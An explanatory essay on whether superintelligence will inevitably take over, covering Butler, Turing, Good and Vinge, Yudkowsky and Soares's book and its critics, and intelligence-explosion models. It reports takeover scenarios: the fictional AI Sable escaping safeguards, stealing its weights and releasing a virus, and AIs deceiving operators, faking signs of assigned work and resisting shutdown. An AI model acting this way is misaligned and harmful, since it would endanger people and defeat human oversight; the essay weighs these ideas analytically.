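# Will Superintelligence Inevitably Take Over from Humanity?

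## What the claims say and where they come from

An AI takeover is a lasting transfer of control over humanity's future from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Writers have predicted one since the 1860s, before electronic computers existed, and their claims range from "this could happen" to "nothing can stop it". The strongest claim is that machines far more intelligent than people must end up in charge. A related claim is that even a machine that only imitates human reasoning, if it does so well enough, already outmatches the humans it imitates.

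The first claim is about superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, uses the word in a stricter sense, for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters because a system that outthinks any single scientist might still be weaker than all the world's laboratories, armies and governments together.

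### Three forms of takeover

Seizure, the form of takeover familiar from films, happens against human wishes. For example, an AI system running a company's data centres could copy itself to computers elsewhere, lock out its operators and use what it now controls to disable anyone who tries to shut it down.

AI can displace people without any hostile act, by gradually taking over the work that gives them influence. Firms replace staff, ministries replace officials and armies replace soldiers, each for ordinary reasons of cost and quality, until a strike or a mutiny no longer threatens anyone. Elections may continue even though those in office no longer need the voters for anything.

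In a handover, people knowingly give authority to AI systems. A parliament might vote to let a system set the national budget, and give up the power to overrule it. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a 1966 version by a writer named Cade. Cade thought that if a government consulted a superhuman machine on policy, restricting the machine's information would spoil its advice, while lifting the restriction would in effect surrender the country to its judgement. Nations would then, in Cade's view, have to choose between installing "mechanical ministers" of their own and being dominated by countries that already had them. A handover can gradually become displacement, and the difference is whether people understand what they are giving away.

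### How developers make present systems

Today's leading AI systems get their abilities from two main stages of training. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across an enormous body of human text. Each wrong guess slightly changes the numbers. This stage is imitation learning, training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, and it produces a language model that can continue almost any text much as a person might. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward results. People rate the model's answers, or a program checks whether code works or a calculation is right. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, so the model can find methods that no human showed it.

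In Amadori and colleagues' account of recent progress, GPT-3 showed how much developers could gain by scaling up language models, human feedback turned such models into conversational systems like ChatGPT, and "reasoning" models then did better at coding, mathematics and science.

The goals of such a system come from training rather than from code written line by line, and developers have to infer them largely from how the system behaves. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend.

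### From Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. It applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler suggested that machines were a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals and plants are by natural selection. He wrote that they were developing far faster than any animal, and that humans would become their domestic animals, kindly treated and probably better off than before. He called this "simply a question of time". In the next paragraph he demanded that every machine be destroyed, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

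Nine years later he returned to the idea in *The Book of the Machines*, three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon*. They contain a treatise by a scholar of an imaginary country, and the mechanism in it is mostly economic. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of the idea, describes it as humans and machines evolving together under market pressure. Anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind his competitors, so everyone improves them and comes to depend on them more. The scholar reckons that people stripped of all machines, and of the knowledge to make more, would die out in six weeks. Some of his countrymen are content to grow more dependent on machines and expect no clash with them, because most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price.

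This 1872 description contains most of the elements of displacement. Displacement does not happen in the novel, though, because the scholar wins the argument and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect machines "to take control" at some stage, in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

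Turing gave two reasons for thinking that machines would overtake people in intelligence, but no argument that they would then take control. He linked the two claims only with the word "therefore" and a mention of Butler. He expected people to be busy trying to understand the machines and keep up with them intellectually, but he did not discuss what goals the machines would have or how they would achieve them. In another broadcast that year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, and said the danger would come within the next thousand years, if it came at all. Commentators still disagree about how far he was joking. In Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing cited, people foresee the takeover and prevent it, but with terrible consequences.

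The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how machines could pull ahead of humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. He argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

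Good began the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not quite the prophet of doom that people often remember. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition leaves open whether people keep control. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good argued that an off switch would not guarantee this. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, later replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed. He concluded that people should watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. He had also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

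In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up a question Turing had not addressed, whether people could stop machines from taking control. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing ways of predicting the future fail. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Vinge did not expect containment to work either. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted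 rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also granted that it might never come, either because machines cannot think or because thought requires hardware that people cannot build. He called the singularity inevitable but observed that people would start it and could still choose some of the conditions in which it starts.

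### The argument as a chain

With the gaps filled in, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence will hold power or seek it.
3. It will prevail over people who oppose it.
4. People cannot prevent any of this, whether by declining to build it, by aligning it or by containing it.

The step about seeking power is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The step about prevailing is usually supported by decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition. Good's intelligence explosion is one account of how a system might get such a lead. In displacement and handover, the system holds power because people gave it the work or the authority, so it need not have any goals and may face no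 opposition. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that people could not have stopped themselves from handing these over.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a present-day version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He encouraged people to think positively about it, while allowing that it could go well or badly.

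Patel agreed with all four premises, but the one about resources and power already contains the word "inevitable". The conclusion is therefore no more certain than that generalisation, for which Sutton offered little support. The conclusion also covers more than takeover, because it includes a future controlled by people enhanced by machines. If they are still people, then humans, of a sort, would have kept control. Vinge's singularity is similarly broad, since he counted human enhancement among the ways of reaching it.

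Many people who expect AI to bring enormous change reject one of the steps in the argument for takeover. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, only one of which ends in takeover. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect superintelligence to escape human control, either in a sudden hostile move or as people gradually cede their functions to it. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" agree that superintelligence is coming soon and will confer overwhelming power, but they expect its operators to keep control, so that a state or company wins. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much or even most human work without overturning the economic and political order, with people remaining at least as owners and consumers.

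One reason given for thinking that humans will be outmatched is that machines could imitate human reasoning. Imitation here means producing the outputs that a reasoning human would produce, whether or not the inner process is the same. Turing made this kind of imitation his test of machine thinking in 1950, with his "imitation game". If a machine can give the same answers as a good engineer, its owners can run it faster than any engineer thinks, make thousands of copies and keep them all working through the night. Together, the copies can outperform human engineers even if no single answer is better than a human's.

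Vinge called the fast-thinking version of this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would amount to much more. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching one human insight. Even if the argument from imitation succeeds, it concerns only the machine's abilities. It gives no reason by itself to expect the machine to seek power, except to the extent that a good imitation of people includes their ambitions.

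### Two senses of "inevitable"

Unconditional inevitability is the claim that takeover will happen whatever people do. Conditional inevitability is the claim that it will happen if someone builds superintelligence, or builds it with present methods. Anyone who steps off a cliff will inevitably fall, but that does not mean anyone has to step off. So a person can be certain of the conditional claim and still try to stop superintelligence from being built.

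The historical authors mostly made weaker claims than their reputations suggest. Turing's claim was conditional, because he assumed only for the sake of argument that the machines were possible. Good's was subject to his proviso about docility. Vinge claimed almost unconditionally that superhuman intelligence would arrive if it is possible, but he left the consequences partly open. Sutton's is the plainest unconditional claim, though it is about succession in his broad sense. Butler declared the outcome certain and then called for a war to prevent it, which makes sense only if the outcome was not certain.

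Butler's imaginary scholar answers that charge in *The Book of the Machines*. He holds that the present fixes the future completely, and that this is a reason to act, because people exert themselves only when they are sure that their exertions have effects. The point is sound. Even if every event has causes that settle it in advance, human decisions are among those causes. Unconditional inevitability is the much stronger claim that the result would be the same whatever people decided.

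The claims that takeover is "likely" or "possible" are weaker still. Takeover is possible if nothing known rules it out, and likely if it is more probable than not. A convincing story of how a system might escape its operators shows only that takeover is possible. Showing that it is likely requires evidence about how often the steps in such a story would hold. The unconditional claim is true only if every step is certain, including that humans would be helpless. If any necessary step is only likely, the conclusion is at best likely. One workable way of preventing takeover would therefore refute the unconditional claim, but takeover could remain quite probable because people may fail to use it.

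There are four competing positions on this chain. Some hold that a superintelligence with its own goals would seize control, because control helps with almost any goal. Others hold that machines need only imitate human reasoning faithfully to outmatch humans, since they can run it faster and in far more copies. A third group expects humans to lose influence gradually, without a revolt, as AI takes over the work their influence depends on. Opponents of these views answer that the outcome depends on what people choose to build and how much authority their institutions let machines have.

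## The case that a superintelligence would seize power

The best-known case that a superintelligence would seize power is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with the aim of building a superintelligence. He soon grew more worried about the risks, and MIRI, whose president is Soares, now tries to stop anyone from building one.

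*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review, quotes the thesis of the book it reviews, which is that if any company or group, anywhere in the world, builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", based on "anything remotely like the present understanding" of the field, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

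Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human extinction is inevitable if someone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. They think someone will build it at some point if nobody intervenes, because companies are openly trying, the profits would be enormous and no law of physics prevents it, so they want an international treaty to halt the research. Their thesis that everyone would die goes further than a prediction of takeover. If a machine took control of the world and kept people alive as pets, the thesis would be wrong, but humanity would still have lost control.

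MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is worded slightly less strongly. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Yudkowsky himself once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier, more academic version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He relied more than Yudkowsky and Soares do on how quickly AI would improve, and less on what it would want. He thought that once machine intelligence reached the human level, it would probably far surpass it within a few years at most, and perhaps within days. One project would then gain a decisive advantage and could form a "singleton", his term for a world with a single decision-making agency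 at the top.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", because engineers cannot tell how a system will behave by looking at the numbers set during training. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behavior.

Training rewards behaviour, so two systems that give the same answers for different reasons receive the same reward. Suppose developers reward a customer-service system whenever customers rate it highly. The system might come to aim at solving customers' problems or at getting high ratings. The developers will see no difference as long as solving problems is the only way to get high ratings. A difference would appear only once the system could get them another way, such as by altering the records.

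A system can have an aim in this sense without having feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess program "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps until it wins. They argue that any training that rewards success at hard tasks will produce this persistence, so a mind that learns to succeed also "is being trained to want". Companies also have commercial reasons to encourage persistence, since an agent that can pursue a task for days is worth more than one that needs instructions at every step.

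They expect the wrong goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave humans tastes that helped them survive and reproduce in the environment of the time. In a modern supermarket, the same tastes lead people to ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system that training had made helpful and honest could turn out to want something strange in a new environment where it had far more power.

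A superintelligence would want resources for almost any purpose (the thesis of instrumental convergence). If its goals did not specifically include keeping people alive, humanity would go extinct, even if the machine hated no one. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper's review of the book in The Argument, lists possible side effects. The machine might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, produce too much waste heat, or take steps to ensure nobody builds a rival.

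### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would have worse weapons, and its officers couldn't even list the weapons they should prepare for. MIRI adds some reasons to expect a gap that wide. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Within a year, machines playing the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

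Three chapters of the book tell the story of an AI called Sable. It evades its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people need its help to treat. Later it improves itself into a full superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to illustrate that the smartest entity on the planet would have many ways to win, including some that no human has imagined. They do not predict this particular sequence of events.

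Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for superintelligence. People can learn from the failures of an AI that is too weak to take control, but once an AI is strong enough, nobody will be able to correct its first serious failure. Engineers will therefore have tested every safety method only on systems that could not have killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. They also cite nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction outpaces its operators, and computer security, where an intelligent opponent, which in this case could be the AI itself, searches for the one case the designers missed.

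### The intelligence explosion

How suddenly an AI could pass from safe to unbeatable depends largely on how fast AI improves once it does the research itself. A simple equation describes I. J. Good's intelligence explosion:

dA/dt = A^r

Here A is the AI's ability, t is time, and r is the strength of the feedback from ability to further progress. If doubling the ability doubles the rate of progress, r is 1. If the rate less than doubles, r is below 1, and if it more than doubles, r is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) analyses this equation with an extra constant, which only changes the unit of time.

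If A starts at 1, the solution is A = e^t when r is 1, and A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise. Three values of r show how different the results are:

| r | Ability at time t | Time taken by each of the first three doublings | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 61 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.999 |

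When r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ability then becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1), or t = 1 when r = 2.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite ability. Something left out of the equation must limit growth by the date at which the equation gives infinity. The case for seizure does not depend on infinite ability, because a decisive advantage only requires a large enough lead. Suppose two projects follow the same curve and one is 0.1 units of time behind. With r = 1, the leader is always about 11 percent ahead. With r = 1/2, the percentage lead shrinks towards zero. With r = 2, the leader has 1.2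 times its rival's ability at t = 0.5, twice at t = 0.9 and eleven times at t = 0.99. A delay of a few months that hardly matters today could then determine which project gains a decisive advantage, if the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's advances.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two opposing effects, which Ord sets out using a standard model from the economics of research:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

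L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does the research, and A measures how efficiently its software uses computing power. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives a total exponent of r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research group Forethought, restates this condition in a form that data could test. In this model, progress speeds up if software efficiency doubles more than once when total research input doubles.

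Ord adds that the most extreme outcomes are less likely because AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time. If rounds have a minimum length, ability can never become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round achieves. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. It might level off well short of the limits of intelligence, for example because training data ran out. That would still be an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word, but it need not produce a nearly omniscient machine.

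### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he argues that nobody has given good reason to expect them to go on improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

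Progress can slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. A single bottleneck can also hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, because they overheat and their smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

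Thorstad's remaining reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He points out that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years.

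Thorstad also thinks the arguments for an explosion are weak. The philosopher David Chalmers supported one by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Bostrom calculated the rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", the effort going into improvement, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making progress. He assumed that as intelligence rises, effort rises and difficulty falls, which makes r equal to 2. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom based the falling difficulty on Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who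 found that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The eighteenfold rise in effort refutes Bostrom's assumption that effort stays constant, but it does not show that feedback would be weak. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, while effort doubled only about four times. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, and Davidson's test requires only more than one. An obvious weakness of this calculation is that better chips also took factories and enormous sums of money, which AI researchers would not supply merely by thinking. Still, it shows that ideas can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion.

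Thorstad's comparison between computing power and performance depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord points out that Elo scores, the usual ratings in chess and Go, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress that looks linear in Elo is exponential in a player's odds of winning. Nobody knows which kind of scale is right for intelligence in general.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) replied to Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying for safety, but they also defend the strong version with evidence about progress in machine learning. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would be worth less than a thousand different people, because the copies would share the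 same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of an excellent researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker candidates. He also accepted a correction to one estimate of the feedback, whose 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42 and so includes values both below and above 1.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one sector helps research in others, and finds that automation can offset diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a large speed-up that eventually runs into limits. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations do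 not imply sustained acceleration, because computing power may run short and checking each improvement may take more resources. A system could even improve forever without getting far. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the last, so that its intelligence never more than doubles.

Past growth is a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion will happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 three researchers fitted a curve like the one for r = 2 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion. Ord shows more generally that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of data whether a process will explode. So in the case for seizure, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility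 whose probability nobody can calculate.

Thorstad's doubts count most against Bostrom's argument. If superintelligence arrives slowly, other projects have time to compete, people have time to react, and it is much harder to argue that a single system would end up in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their own argument would still hold.

### What the reviewers dispute

Piper accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She agrees that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular concern for people would defeat any attempt to contain it, and compares such attempts to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies from their parents. But she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend an assumption on which everything else depends, that nobody can soon build a machine that is superintelligent at answering questions and has no long-term goals beyond that. If someone could, people might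 get their cancer cures from a much better version of ChatGPT that never makes plans of its own. She thinks their urgency depends on a second undefended assumption, that it makes no sense to wait for further warning signs.

Neil Chilson makes a stronger version of the point about goals in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that this builds their conclusion into the definition, because prediction does not require steering. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a journey will take but cannot drive the car. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online resources that the two blend together at a high level, since a system may have to run experiments to predict the physical world well. Chilson replies that a system that cannot experiment will just predict less well. A weather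 model that could run experiments would be more accurate but still would not control the weather.

Chilson is right about the logic, but his description of the technology is out of date. He writes that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software, which people design and can understand. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to plan and carry out long tasks, so much of the planning is also learned in training rather than designed. This objection weakens Piper's version less, because she asks only whether a superintelligence without goals is possible. She concedes that the companies are not trying to build one. She guesses that their current projects will produce systems superintelligent in some respects but well short of general superintelligence.

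Kraus's review centers on three questions he considers unsettled. The first is how hard alignment is, which bears on whether a superintelligence would have the wrong goals. He thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because natural selection had no engineer to pause it, run tests and change course. People might also use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls the second claim rather bold. He finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use.

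Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, argues that growing an AI may even help align it. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and when they misbehave their motives are usually easy to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage. Collier replies that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She does not expect the same fixes to work on much more capable systems, but she complains that the evidence seems to make no difference to Yudkowsky's conclusion, since he already predicted alien goals in 2006, when he still assumed that people would design AIs by hand.

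Kraus's second question is whether a hostile AI would succeed in seizing power. Each of Sable's steps depends on somebody's carelessness, and better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make several of those steps harder. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate and leave humans out. They assume that alignment has failed for nearly all of the agents. Chilson adds that markets and societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict in detail.

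Kraus's last question about the claim that **there is no second try** is what will happen before superintelligence arrives. When the story of Sable begins, the AI can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI released the virus. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with such capable machines, and expects visible disruption along the way to alarm the public and prompt governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks.

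Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. If each AI is only somewhat better than the last, people can learn from the earlier ones. She notes that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in between. In response to an earlier version of her essay, Yudkowsky said his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. MIRI makes the same point in the online resources it published with the book, and in the book's story, Sable at first holds back from improving itself because, like humans, it does not know how to align its successor.

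Yudkowsky is right that there must be some first system capable of taking over, however gradual the approach. But how confident anyone should be of disaster depends heavily on how much each system improves on the last. If the first dangerous system closely resembles the last harmless one, safety methods that worked on the harmless one have a fair chance of working again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes this kind of continuity. It predicts that AI will pass the human level and accepts that progress may accelerate, but it predicts no large jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Under that assumption, developers could test their methods at each small step. An intelligence explosion could still fit many such steps into a few weeks, and developers would then have to choose between testing each system properly and keeping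 up with their rivals.

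## The case that imitating human reasoning is enough to outmatch humans

The argument from imitation requires only a machine that reasons as well as a capable human, whereas the argument for seizure assumes one far more intelligent than any person. The imitation argument goes back to the test Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### Turing's imitation game

Turing began with a party game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying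 the machine after five minutes of questions.

Turing noticed that the game is harder on the machine than on the human. A man trying to pass for a machine would give himself away at once with slow and inaccurate arithmetic, while a machine has to hide how good its arithmetic is. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100. Later in the paper, he says a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

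A machine that passes for a competent person in the game can therefore do at least what the questions tested, and it may do other things far better. How much a pass shows depends on how hard the test is. The argument from imitation requires a machine that could run a laboratory for a year, and five minutes of typed conversation cannot show whether a machine could do that.

### Work, deception and prediction

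People who think imitation is enough may have different advantages in mind. The most obvious is that a machine that reasons as well as a person can also think faster, remember more and be copied any number of times. If people cannot tell it from a human, it can also deceive them, and it might model people better than they can model it. Turing's imitation game already involves all of these advantages, since the machine has to answer well, conceal what it is and judge which mistakes a person would plausibly make.

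In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes what an AI could achieve through deception. It could rent servers by posing as an ordinary customer, since nobody has to turn up in person, recruit human allies with threats or promises of better treatment once AI was in charge, and fake the signs that it was doing its assigned work. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks talk alone could be enough. According to *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures, he pointed to the invasion of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as proof that a persuasive speaker can have a building invaded without going there.

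Hinton was talking about a superintelligence, which he expects to be much more persuasive than any human. A machine that only imitates people is about as convincing as the people it imitates, and banks and police forces already deal with convincing human fraudsters. Its advantage is that it can make many attempts at once. Ten thousand copies can each approach a different person at the same time, and perhaps only one copy has to succeed.

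It is unclear whether language models would predict people better than people would predict them. The models train on far more writing by and about people than anyone could read, and their developers cannot tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights. But developers can put copies of a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time and recording what happens, which nobody can do to a person. The argument from imitation is therefore strongest when it is about work rather than prediction.

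### Speed, copies and shared learning

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, however long they take.

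A good enough imitation of a human, run on enough fast computers, would give its owners the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. It would not automatically give them the quality form, as Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast suggests. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually produce the others, since a huge and fast workforce of human-level researchers could design better minds. That answer depends on recursive self-improvement, so it is open to the same doubts about how strong the feedback would be. The argument from imitation doesn't need self-improvement if speed and numbers are enough to outmatch humans.

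Digital copies can also share what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton explains that the knowledge in a brain is tied to that brain and dies with it. People pass knowledge on by getting others to imitate what they say and do, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical digital models can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data. In the lecture that Stellar Moments summarises, he compared this to a thousand students who each take a different course and all end up knowing the content of every course.

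A system trained to imitate many experts could therefore have broader knowledge than any of them. A person might know tax law or virology well, but hardly anyone knows both, let alone several hundred other subjects. Hinton's method works during training, however. Copies whose weights stay fixed while they work can share only what they write down for each other. They can still read and write much faster than people, but like human colleagues, they have to decide what is worth passing on.

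### What the copies could do

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that is no better than a skilled person but works 20 times as fast. Together, the copies do as much work per hour as two million people. If they run all 168 hours of the week, they match about 8.4 million employees who each work 40 hours.

These totals assume that the work divides perfectly, but many tasks have steps that can't start until earlier ones are finished. The table shows how long a project of two million person-days would take if some of the work had to happen in sequence and the rest divided evenly among the workers.

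| Share of the work that must happen in order | 100,000 people | 100,000 copies at 20 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 1 day |
| 0.01% | 220 days | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 2,020 days | 101 days |
| 1% | 20,020 days | 1,001 days |

If just 1 percent of the work must be done in strict order, the copies do the work of about 2,000 people rather than two million, and most of them are idle most of the time. But they still finish 20 times as fast as the same number of humans would, because working faster also shortens the steps that extra workers can't speed up. *Superintelligence 5* similarly argues that someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

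Waiting limits the gains from faster thinking. If people spend half of a project's time waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to deliver parts, a team that thinks 20 times as fast still needs 52.5 percent of the original time, so it finishes less than twice as fast.

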